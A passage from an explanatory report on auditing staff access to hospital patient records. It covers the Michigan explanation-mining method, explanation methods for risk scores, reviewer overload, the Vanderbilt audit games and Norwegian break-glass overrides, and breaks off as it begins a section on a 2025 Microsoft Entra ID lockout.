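Explaining 94% of accesses would still leave nearly 39,000 to check on an average day in the Michigan log, which had about 640,000. At five minutes each, that would take more than 3,200 hours. Fabbri's research later became a company, Maize Analytics, and a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) advertises filtering out 95–99% of accesses. In a hospital with a million accesses a day, 10,000 to 50,000 would remain. The slide also advertises ranking accesses by how suspicious they are,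 so a product built to find reasons for access still needed some kind of risk score. Hospitals can also combine the search for reasons with rules, as Hedda and colleagues did when they measured how many rule-flagged accesses had a clinical reason.

### When the path is wrong or missing

Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the software would explain an access that had no reason. They paired staff and patients at random to make a fake log as long as the real one, mixed the two logs, and measured what share of the explained accesses came from the real log. They called this share precision, but it differs from the precision of a detector's flags, which is the share of flags that are correct.

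With the broad groups and the original data, about 93% of the explained accesses were real and the rest were fake. The real share fell to 66% after the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology data. They suggested using narrower groups for some kinds of data, because sharing a broad group with the person who ordered a drug is weaker evidence than sharing one with the doctor who saw the patient.

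The test was also easy, because a randomly chosen employee and patient had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of appearing together in the real log. People who snoop tend to choose someone they know, such as a colleague or neighbour, who may well be a patient of their own team. The software would clear a nurse who reads a colleague's record out of curiosity on her own ward, because she is in the same group as the doctor treating that colleague. It would also clear someone who has a good reason to open one part of a record but then reads the psychiatric notes, because the templates link a user to a patient regardless of which screens the user opened.

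An old appointment could also count as the reason for a new access, because the mining algorithm did not add date conditions. This mattered little when the data covered only a few weeks, but a hospital that searched ten years of appointments would need to add such conditions.

Once the software clears an access, a person may never look at it. A project description on the research site CPS-VO presents this as the benefit, since the privacy officer no longer has to review those accesses by hand. The patient could still notice a problem the software missed. If the portal shows that a nurse opened her record because he works with her doctor, and the nurse is her former husband, she has grounds to complain. This is a good reason to keep the patient list that Fabbri and LeFevre started with, even if the hospital mainly wants to save its auditors time.

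Missing data has the opposite effect and leaves proper accesses unexplained. Nurses who insert drips throughout the hospital had more unexplained accesses than almost any other department, because the data did not record why each of them had treated a patient. Anaesthetists and records staff also ranked high. These people move between teams or serve all of them, and a privacy officer who worked through the unexplained accesses would keep seeing their names. Shared records add to the missing data, because if the patient's appointment was at another hospital, that part of the path is in the other hospital's database.

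At first, the method would not explain our nurse's access on the unfamiliar ward, because her group belongs to her usual ward. Michigan's medication table lists who gave each drug, so once she has given the medicines and recorded it, a direct path connects her to the patient. An audit the next morning would find the reason for her access, but a live check when she opened the record would not. The method therefore suits review after the event, and a hospital that used it to block access would stop her from giving the medicines that justify the access.

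*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) describes an extended system that also uses a patient's diagnosis to look for a clinical or operational reason for an access. The system matches departments to the conditions they treat, so a cancer diagnosis, for instance, can explain an access by someone in oncology even if no appointment names them. Adding diagnoses doubled the share of first accesses explained, and the share of all accesses explained was again above 94%. The change should help employees whose work leaves few traces in the appointment data. It also weakens the link required between employee and patient, because the system can now explain an oncology nurse's access to any cancer patient's record, including that of a neighbour whom other people are treating.

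### What explains the nurse's score

Suppose the hospital instead uses the invented scoring model and has connected it to the staff rota, but nobody updated the rota when the nurse moved. She still scores 0.50, and the software flags every score of 0.50 or more. She accessed the record because of the medicines, but arithmetic explains her score, and software can present that explanation in two ways.

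A feature contribution is the part of a score that comes from one input. Shapley values, which the SHAP method estimates, are a common way to calculate it. Imagine revealing the facts about an access one at a time and noting how much the model's expected output changes when a particular fact appears. The change may depend on which facts came earlier, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

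φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already revealed, and v(S) is the expected output given those inputs. The sum covers every set that leaves out input i. In a linear model with independent inputs the order makes no difference, because revealing input i always changes the expected output by the same amount. The formula then reduces to:

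φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average xᵢ)

The short formula works for the model's weighted sum, z, because z is linear, but it doesn't work for the score calculated from z. The averages in this table are invented, like the weights. The last column gives the score the nurse would have had if that fact alone had been different.

| Input | Weight | Nurse | Average | Contribution to z | Score if changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
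| Patient is a colleague | +2 | 1 | 0.02 | +1.96 | 0.12 |
| Patient is on another ward | +1.5 | 1 | 0.20 | +1.20 | 0.18 |
| It is night | +0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.35 | 0.38 |
| Rota places her on the ward | −2 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.60 | 0.12 |

An average access has a z of −5.11. The four contributions add up to 5.11, which brings hers to 0.

Based on the contributions, a reviewer would look at the colleague first and the rota second. The contributions also depend on which other accesses are used for comparison. If these were all at night, the hour would contribute nothing. The inputs aren't really independent either, since nurses on an unfamiliar ward are probably missing from its rota more often than others. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values. They differ in how they fill in the inputs not yet revealed, so two versions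 can divide the same score differently without either containing a mistake.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have avoided the flag. The nurse only just reached the cut-off, so any of the four changes would have been enough. The smallest change to z would have been to open the record by day, but that explanation is useless to someone giving the night's medicines and could help a snooper avoid being flagged. It is better to use the rota. If the explanation is "she would have scored 0.12 if the rota had placed her on this ward", the reviewer can check the rota and the hospital can correct it. But if the hospital had never connected the rota to the model, neither kind of explanation would include it.

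*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) argues that an explanation should help people act on a decision and contest it, and cites research showing that judges do not find counterfactuals intuitive. The entry in the medication table would help a nurse defend herself at a disciplinary hearing more than any explanation of her score would.

### Whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

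The most relevant evidence comes from fraud detection, where people also review cases that a model has scored. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recruited 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, for 3,735 case reviews. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley value, shown as a bar chart and in words. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but three made them clearly more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50–60%. One of the three used counterfactual cases as its baseline, which differs from explaining an access with a plain sentence about the rota.

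Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little to gain from this result. The result is worrying for a hospital because a privacy officer who becomes surer without becoming more accurate may be quicker to accuse someone.

Studies of other tasks mostly agree. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations for clinical decisions. Clinicians' trust and confidence generally rose, but their mental workload frequently rose too, and most studies had fewer than 25 clinicians. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no sign that explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong. When the AI's prediction was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the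 prediction was correct, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only the prediction did better than the AI, and the share was lower among those who read explanations designed to persuade.

One exception, which may matter for access to records, is that explanations can help when they give people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but did little for judging whether a text was positive or negative. People can already tell an angry review from a happy one, so an explanation adds little there, but few know which words suggest that a review is fake.

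By that standard, a list of feature contributions offers a privacy officer little, since the officer can already see from the log that the access happened at night and from personnel data that the patient was a colleague. The Michigan method should help more, because it retrieves an appointment or a drug record that the officer would otherwise have to search for. This is only a reasonable guess, though, since nobody in these experiments was reviewing access to patient records.

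Whether people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice may also matter. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained AI advice with a method that collects the person's and the AI's judgments independently and then combines them. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the AI's advice, while the independent method raised accuracy by three percentage points. The independent method did worse in some tests with fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

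A hospital could apply this by having the privacy officer read the rota, the appointments and the medication record before seeing the score. The hospital would also have to include some accesses that the software had not flagged, or the officer would know that every case in the queue had been flagged.

To check whether this works, a hospital could borrow the design of *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated security alerts with four styles of explanation. The researchers measured accuracy, time, workload and trust separately, so they could tell reviewers who were right from those who only felt sure. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. Participants could label an alert a real threat, a false positive or a benign anomaly. The last label would fit our nurse,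 whose access was unusual but proper.

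## Vanderbilt: choosing which alerts people review

A privacy officer can only correct a flag she has time to review, and the organisations that Hedda and colleagues describe have only one or two part-time reviewers. Suppose the hypothetical hospital group, whose detector raised 10,089 flags a day, has two officers who each review 50 flags a day. They would need about 101 days to review one day's flags. If they reviewed 100 of each day's flags at random, they would find on average fewer than one of the 90 improper accesses that the software had flagged that day.

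On a working day in 2017, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville accessed patient records around 1.8 million times, and the monitoring software raised more than 30,000 flags. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) call these flags alerts in *Get Your Workload in Order*. Two officers reviewing 100 flags a day between them would need more than a year of working days to get through that one day's flags. Researchers at Vanderbilt therefore studied which flags officers should review.

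### Testing the usual rules

Hedda and colleagues tested rules such as those for co-workers and relatives on 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. They compared how often high-risk patterns occurred with how often theory predicted, and looked for clinical reasons behind the flagged accesses. Three of these researchers also worked on the Vanderbilt games described below.

Suppose one in every 1,000 possible pairs of employee and patient shares a surname. If staff open records without regard to surnames, we would expect about 8,000 of 8 million accesses to involve a shared surname. If the log has 20,000, shared surnames occur more often than chance would predict. Hedda and colleagues found that specific flags did occur more often than expected.

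The extra accesses may be snooping or may have an innocent cause. Staff and their families are often treated at the hospital where the staff work, so colleagues and relatives will also appear in the log for proper reasons. The test did not compare flags with confirmed cases of misuse, so it cannot show that any of the rules finds improper access better than chance.

Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses. The true share is probably higher, because a longer list of reasons would explain more and some evidence is recorded late. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Daniel Fabbri, one of the researchers, gave the example of a doctor who sees a patient but writes the note 24 hours later. An interviewee in Becker's Hospital Review (2019) said that investigations often find a valid reason, such as a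 consultation or a new member of the care team.

In the hypothetical hospital group, removing 16% to 43% of the flags would still leave 5,751 to 8,475 a day, or 58 to 85 days of work for the two officers. In *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda (2018) then proposed a supervised model that uses clinical context, arguing that fixed rules ignore the statistics of the data. Fabbri, who chaired her thesis committee, was the founder of Maize Analytics and so had a commercial interest in showing that simple rules were not enough.

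### Reviewing at random

If officers always start with the most serious kind of flag, a snooper who learns this can snoop in a way that raises only a kind they never reach. *Audit Games* (Blocki and colleagues, 2013) had already modelled this problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the hospital commits to a plan for spending its inspection time and an employee who knows the plan chooses the best response. The hospital doesn't have to keep the plan secret, because an employee may know that officers review one flag in six without knowing which one.

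In simple notation, θ is the chance that an officer reviews a given flag, G is what the snooper gains if nobody reviews it, and P is the penalty if somebody does:

expected payoff = (1 − θ)G − θP

Snooping stops paying once θ reaches G / (G + P).

In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) set G and P in points, with advice from an expert. For an employee who shares the patient's surname, G is 400 and P is 2,000, so the employee no longer expects to gain from snooping when officers review one flag in six. For a co-worker in the same department, G is 400 and P is 2,250, so the threshold is about 15%.

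On an average working day, Vanderbilt had about 197 same-surname flags and 29 co-worker flags. The table compares two ways the officers could allocate their reviews if they had time for 38.

| Plan | Co-worker flags reviewed | Snooper's payoff | Same-surname flags reviewed | Snooper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-worker flags first | 29 of 29 | −2,250 | 9 of 197 | +290 |
| Random choice within each kind | 5 of 29 | −57 | 33 of 197 | −2 |

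The researchers rated a missed co-worker case as more harmful than a missed case involving a relative, which is a reason to review co-worker flags first, but doing so leaves relatives' records almost unprotected. Under the second plan, neither kind of snooping is worthwhile for the snooper, and the officers do no more work. The same calculation for all seven kinds of flag in the 2019 paper gives about 72 reviews a day out of 461 flags, which two officers could manage.

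The 2018 game is more realistic in that the number of flags varies from day to day and some kinds may take longer to review than others. The hospital draws the order of the kinds at random each time and caps the time spent on each, so that one kind with many flags cannot use up the whole day's review time. Yan and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if the order is fixed, which means no known method is fast for every large case. They used an approximation, which came within about 1% of the best plan in a small artificial test when it searched finely enough.

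The study then applied the game to 28 working days of Vanderbilt's logs, which contained 48.6 million accesses. Four rules (same surname, same department, same address, and homes within half a mile) and their combinations produced about 420 flags a day. The game's plan did better than three simpler ones: a random order, random caps, and starting with the most harmful kind of flag. Starting with the most harmful kind did very poorly because snoopers could predict it. With 90 or more reviews a day, the game's plan deterred every snooper in the model.

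The researchers took the flag counts from real logs, but the snoopers were imaginary. They assumed that each of 50 sampled employees was willing to snoop and would calculate the odds perfectly, and they acknowledged that the gains and penalties were ad hoc. The test's 420 flags were also a small part of the 30,000 that Vanderbilt's software raised. Ninety reviews covered about 21% of the flags in the test, and the same share of 30,000 would be about 6,400 a day. The study is better evidence about how to divide a given number of reviews than about how many a hospital needs.

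A weakness that matters more to staff is that the formula lets a hospital do fewer reviews by punishing people more harshly. Doubling the penalty for same-surname snooping to 4,000 points lowers the threshold from one flag in six to one in 11, or from 33 reviews a day to 18. This looks attractive only because, in the model, officers never punish a proper access. They also never miss an improper one. If officers recognised only half of the improper accesses they reviewed, then at the original 2,000-point penalty they would have to review a third of the same-surname flags, about 66 a day, to deter the same snooper.

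### Warning people before the record opens

The 2019 game adds a warning for record requests that match a rule. Before the record opens, the software can show a message that the access may be investigated and let the person choose whether to continue, which can prevent a breach. The officers decide later which accesses to review.

The software doesn't warn everybody. For each flag, the plan sets four probabilities that add up to 1:

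| | Officer reviews later | Nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | p₁ | q₁ |
| No warning | p₀ | q₀ |

The warning has to be credible, so the plan must satisfy q₁G − p₁P ≤ 0. A snooper who sees the warning then expects to gain nothing by continuing.

Suppose Vanderbilt's officers can review only 10% of the same-surname flags, about 20 a day. Without warnings, a snooper expects to gain 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160 points, so they go ahead, and 90% of the time nobody reviews the access. If the software shows the warning for 60% of the flags and the officers choose all their reviews from those, anyone who sees the warning faces a one-in-six chance of review, which is just enough to deter a snooper. The other 40% of requests get no warning and no review, so a snooper now snoops without review 40% of the time, down from 90%, for the same number of reviews.

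Yan and colleagues tested the idea on 10.75 million accesses from 56 working days, counting each pair of employee and patient once a day. In their main setting, warnings improved the hospital's expected score in the model by 16% with 30 reviews a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. Nobody measured whether snooping fell. Calculating the plan took 0.06 seconds per flag, so staff would hardly notice a delay. The model assumes a single, perfectly rational snooper each day. A snooper might cancel after a warning and try again until no warning appears, so the hospital has to keep some reviews back for repeated requests.

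People with proper reasons to open a record also see the warnings. Over three months, 18.6% of users who saw Vanderbilt's existing, unoptimised warning gave up on opening the record. In the worked case, warning on 60% of 197 daily flags would produce about 118 warnings a day, and at the same rate about 22 people would give up. Because snooping is rare, the researchers treated those who quit as ordinary users deterred by the message. Our nurse, about to open a colleague's record at night, could be one of them, leaving the patient waiting for the medicines.

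The researchers included this harm as a cost of 1, 5 or 10 points for each person who gave up, compared with 400 points or more for a missed case of snooping. They noted that no perfect measure of this cost exists. The value chosen matters a great deal because, according to one of their theorems, warnings stop being worthwhile once their total expected cost exceeds the harm of a missed case. For same-surname flags at the start of an average day, this happens at about 11 points per person, just above the highest value they tried. The warnings are therefore not worthwhile at that point in the day for a hospital that thinks a delayed dose is more than 1/36 as bad as a missed case.

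Vanderbilt's actual policy was simpler than the game. *VUMC warns employees about inappropriately accessing EHR systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Vanderbilt's break-glass pop-ups automatically triggered a detailed audit, and that the privacy office had added random audits of other patients' records. A pop-up on every VIP record is easier to explain to staff than one that appears 60% of the time. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial at another hospital, where the warning came by email after the access.

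### When most flags are false alarms

In the hypothetical hospital group, an officer who reviews 50 randomly chosen flags a day will see an improper access about once every two days. If she dismissed every flag without reading it, she would be right more than 99% of the time. The likely result is what security teams call alert fatigue, in which people stop giving new alerts proper attention after enough false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which false alarms often led people to stop using an automated aid altogether. Neither Vanderbilt game includes alert fatigue. A hospital could measure it by adding realistic test cases to the queue and counting how many the officers catch.

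People can also trust software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the software did not flag it. A privacy officer would make the first mistake by accusing the nurse because her score was high, and the second by assuming that an unflagged access must be proper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate. They anchored on the score, and in some conditions racial disparities in their decisions grew.

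The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In a hospital, the effect of this extra work would depend on whether closing or pursuing a flag is easier. If an officer can close a flag with one click but needs three phone calls to pursue it, more snooping will be missed. If every flag goes to the employee's manager unless the officer writes a justification for closing it, more innocent staff will be reported.

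Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* also supports having officers decide before they see the score, which would let a hospital measure how much they defer to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a measure that counts how often someone starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing wrong advice. It also notes that findings on time pressure conflict, so a hospital cannot assume that officers will defer less if they have more time per flag, though they would still need that time to call the ward.

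Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their review is working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks rather than looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. A privacy officer reviewing an alert about a nurse would make a similar mistake by confirming only that the nurse has a valid login and works at the hospital.

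The same paper gives an example of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A hospital buying a detector could ask suppliers how many flags its staff would have to review to catch a given share of improper accesses, and test the answer on its own logs.

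### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that adding a human reviewer can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the software makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

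He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt without fixing it, and lets the agency and the supplier blame the person overseeing it. In a hospital, for example, management could tell patients that a privacy officer reviews suspicious accesses when she has time to check only 100 of 10,089 flags, about 1%. If a snooper got through, she would have to explain why she missed the case.

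The evidence for the first step is less solid than Green's conclusion suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. This weakens the claim that reviewers fail in real workplaces, but it gives a hospital no reason to assume that its own reviewers will succeed.

A privacy officer also has an easier job than Green's judge in one respect, because the judge has to predict what a defendant will do, while the officer is asking about something that has already happened and can often look up the answer. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the software's output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. Checking a rota is easy if it is up to date and the officer has access to it. The investigations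 that traced an alert to a consultation or a new team member show that reviewers can clear people, at least when they have time to investigate.

Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public review and approval before using it. He does not want to ban algorithms or remove people from these decisions. He designed the proposal for governments, so it would fit an NHS trust more easily than a private hospital in Nashville, but he notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. A hospital could adopt the evidence requirement on its own. Before switching on a detector, it would have to show how many flags its officers can review in a day, how many planted cases they catch, and how often they wrongly accuse someone.

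Approval in advance would not help a nurse whom the software later flags, so the hospital would still need someone who can check her shift and close the flag before it reaches a disciplinary file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people who set objectives and review a system's overall performance can oversee many decisions, but notice harm to individuals late.

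## Norway: overriding a refusal in an emergency

Break-glass access lets staff correct a wrong refusal without waiting for an administrator or a privacy officer. The hospital relies on their judgment when they open the record and checks that judgment afterwards. Researchers and state auditors have studied this arrangement in Norway, where staff overrode refusals so often that hospitals could not keep up with the checks.

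If nobody has updated the staffing data for the nurse on the unfamiliar ward, an override would usually go like this:

1. The access policy refuses her request because nothing in the system links her to the patient.
2. A message warns her that the record is restricted and that the system will log an override.
3. She chooses a reason from a list or types one. Some systems also ask for her password again.
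4. The record opens for a limited time. Some systems open only part of it, and she has to repeat the override to see more.
5. The system saves her name, the patient, the time and the reason, so that someone can review the override later.

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, describes two kinds of override. The routine override is for lawful, ordinary work that the access rules failed to anticipate, such as answering a patient's phone call or advising another ward, and the emergency override is for real emergencies. Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, tells organisations to document the justification for each emergency override and follow it up as a nonconformity (a departure from normal procedure). If the patient's life or health is at stake, staff may use the emergency override to open information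 that the patient has asked to have blocked.

### How often staff overrode refusals

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Published accounts give different figures. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, reported from the researchers' talk that about 25% of accesses were overrides, concentrated in certain wards. Hystad gives a figure of 17%, citing Røstad's later doctoral thesis, based on one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that about 45% of users used overrides, and that staff opened about half of some 100,000 patient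 records this way.

The review's figure and the lower ones can both be true, because 17% of accesses could easily involve half of all patients. Hystad's numbers suggest that they did. He reports 54,096 routine overrides, or 17% of accesses, and 67 emergency overrides, or 0.07%. These percentages cannot have the same base, because 54,096 is 17% of about 318,000 and 67 is 0.07% of about 96,000. The figures fit if 54,096 and 67 are counts of patient records, out of roughly 100,000, and 17% is the share of accesses. Staff would then have used the routine override on just over half the records, as the review says.

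| | Routine override | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|
| Count for one month | 54,096 | 67 |
| Time to review at five minutes each | 4,508 hours | 5.6 hours |

If the counts are of records, the actual workload would be larger, because several people may have overridden a refusal for the same patient. Reviewers with as little time as those at Vanderbilt could check every emergency override but at most a tiny fraction of the routine ones. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis that simulated the problem, concluded that checking even a few per cent of the overrides at a large hospital would be a very big job.

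Staff had ordinary reasons for overriding so many refusals. Doctors may revise a diagnosis several times and send the patient back and forth between departments, while the access rules follow the organisation chart. At Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A project there interviewed 17 people who often overrode refusals. About half found doing so irritating, and the rest said you get used to it.

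### Why the stated reasons were little help

The warning only works if people stop to think about it, so getting used to overrides weakens it. Epic warned that staff would click the first option on the list, and among the most frequent users at Rikshospitalet, one in three did not consciously choose a reason. A doctor in a hurry, a secretary doing routine paperwork and an employee looking up a neighbour can all pick the same option, and a reviewer reading the log cannot tell them apart. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and the reasons were uninformative.

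Requiring a typed reason does not solve this if the software accepts any text. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested the record systems at four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014 and found that all four accepted any word or character as a reason (*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*). Staff said the preset reasons did not suit their work, which may explain why some people bypassed them.

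None of the four trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. They made a few checks, mostly when patients asked, and the auditors thought discovering snooping would be almost a matter of chance. In three of the four Oslo departments tested, staff had borrowed each other's logins, so the name in the log could be wrong.

The time limit had a serious flaw at the University Hospital of North Norway. When one employee overrode a refusal, other staff could also open the record through their normal access for 24 hours, across the boundary between physical and mental health care. They did not have to give a reason, so a reviewer who checked only the override log would have missed their access.

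Two of the trusts, in Oslo and Trondheim, did not use the emergency override. Staff there had to use normal access or the routine override in emergencies, so the number of emergency overrides in a log is a poor guide to the number of emergencies.

Medication alerts are a larger measured example of the same habit. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode more than four million alerts. They gave no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override" from the menu. They typed a reason for fewer than one in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh". Dismissing a drug warning is a different decision from opening a restricted record, but the forms are similar, and people in a hurry probably fill them in the same way.

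### The cost of a wrong refusal

Hospitals could stop the habit by removing the override, but some legitimate requests would then fail when a patient needs treatment. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework* warns that blocking legitimate access may worsen a patient's condition and can lead to death. An unconscious patient cannot supply the missing information, and the doctor may not be able to wait for an administrator to restore access. Designers of railway signals or nuclear controls normally refuse access when in doubt, but Hystad notes that the rule in health care is to grant it. American law requires health care organisations to have a procedure for accessing electronic records in an emergency.

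These studies did not count patients injured because of a refusal, but surveys that Hystad cites show how often access controls interfered with work. Among 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from doing a task. Of the 206 hospital staff in another survey, 25% said they had not looked at a patient's record before providing care. Slow logins, rather than refusals, may have caused some of that.

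Reviewing overrides more strictly can also affect care, because a nurse who expects to be accused may decide to manage without the record. In the survey of 395 staff, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it. In a survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read.

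There is still a good case for narrowing the override. In the same survey of 395 staff, 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. They may not have used an override, but one that accepts any reason gives curious employees an easy way into records the rules would otherwise protect. Honest staff also learn to click through the warning when they are refused access unnecessarily.

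The disagreement is therefore more about how to reduce the need for an override than about whether to keep one. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, accepts that clinicians must be able to bypass access controls in emergencies, and argues for fitting the normal rules to the way care is delivered. Røstad and Edsberg had already found that the informative reasons in the log were useful for this. For example, if nurses on one ward keep writing that they are covering for another ward, the hospital can correct their access so that they aren't refused next time.

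Norway's main attempt to do this is decision-based access, which ties permission to a decision about a patient's care. If a surgeon orders a check-up to take place one year after an operation, the doctor who does the check-up can open the record because of that order, even if they have never met the patient. The Michigan software searched for such links after someone had opened a record, whereas decision-based access requires the link to exist beforehand. Somebody therefore has to record the decision in time, which is not always possible when a patient suddenly gets worse.

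Sørlandet Hospital introduced the method in 2012. The software could not match everyone's work, and staff found frequent overrides cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider access than planned. Wider access would reduce the number of overrides without necessarily improving privacy, since staff can now open some records without giving a reason. A hospital that reports fewer overrides should also report how much it widened normal access.

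### What Norway has added since

Oslo University Hospital tried automated monitoring in a pilot that ended in 2012. The software compared about 7.3 million accesses with eight patterns of unusual use. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and clinic managers followed up 29. That workload is manageable, but it is unclear from these figures how many of the 29 were improper or how much snooping the software missed.

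Patients can now do some of the checking themselves. On Helsenorge, the national health portal, the *Patient records* page offers them a list of hospital employees who have opened their record. For health data shared between providers, the portal's *How health data about you is shared* describes a log with the date, the person's name, the type of data and the reason for access. But if a snooping neighbour chose a plausible reason from a list, the patient will see that same reason, and someone at the hospital will still have to check whether it was true.

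### Checking patients' own rules in advance

Patients can also help decide in advance who may open their records. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, Muslim and Grégoire (2026) propose software that checks a patient's rules before they take effect. Many existing systems compare rules only when somebody requests a record, so contradictory rules can accumulate, and a patient may believe she has blocked a doctor when she hasn't.

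In the proposal, each rule permits or refuses one health professional access to a single record or to a whole episode of care, such as a hospital stay. A new rule starts as a draft. The software rejects the draft if it would stop a professional from reading a record they wrote, since authors and patients always keep access. The software also checks for an active rule that does the opposite for the same professional and the same record or episode. The draft becomes active only if the software finds no conflict.

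However, the formulas as written can fail to enforce a patient's refusal. Suppose a patient permits a doctor to see her whole hospital stay but refuses him one psychiatric note from it. The check compares only rules with exactly the same target, so it finds no conflict between the rule about the stay and the rule about the note. Access requires only one active rule that permits it, so the rule about the stay lets the doctor read the note despite her refusal. The proposal is meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

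Emergency access works differently from the Norwegian overrides because it depends on medical readings instead of a typed reason:

1. The clinician logs in, identifies the patient biometrically and sends readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level from connected devices.
2. The software uses fixed criteria to decide whether the readings match an emergency, such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction.
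3. A fixed table lists which categories of past care are relevant to that emergency.
4. A separate authority verifies the request and issues a digital token that expires after a set time.
5. The token opens only the relevant parts of the record, and the system logs its use. The patient's own rules cannot block this access.

A reviewer would find these readings much more useful than "Gjgfh", because they are evidence that an emergency was under way.

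Muslim and Grégoire tested the design only in simulations with synthetic data. With 100,000 draft rules, a fifth of which contained planted conflicts or duplicates, checking a new rule took 7.69 milliseconds on average. Ordinary access decisions took under seven milliseconds, which was faster than a standard system. They did not report how long the emergency procedure takes from start to finish, although a delay would matter most there.

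They also measured how much of an invented 500-item record the software would disclose in six kinds of emergency. The share ranged from 7% for low blood sugar to 22% for trauma. The software therefore withheld most of the record, but no clinicians checked whether it withheld anything they needed. If a past allergic reaction is filed under a skin clinic visit and the table does not link that category to the emergency, the doctor will not see it.

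Our nurse would probably have more trouble getting the record under this proposal than in Norway. She did not write it, and the patient's rules are unlikely to name a nurse who joined the ward that evening. If the patient is stable, the readings will not indicate an emergency either, so the software will refuse her the record she needs to give the night's medicines. A Norwegian routine override would let her read it, even if she gave only a single letter as her reason.

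## Microsoft, April 2025: false alarms that locked users out of cloud accounts

Break-glass access only helps staff who have already logged in. A cloud identity service can block the login itself, which usually shuts them out of every system they use. Over the Easter weekend of 2025, a mistake at Microsoft caused Entra ID to lock out users at many organisations at once. Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, manages logins for businesses, universities and health services.

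### How a signal becomes a lockout

Two parts of Entra ID work together. ID Protection rates the risk, and Conditional Access applies the customer's rules to the rating. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes two separate ratings. Login risk is the probability that the person logging in is not the account's owner. Account risk is the probability that an intruder has the owner's credentials. A decision takes four steps:

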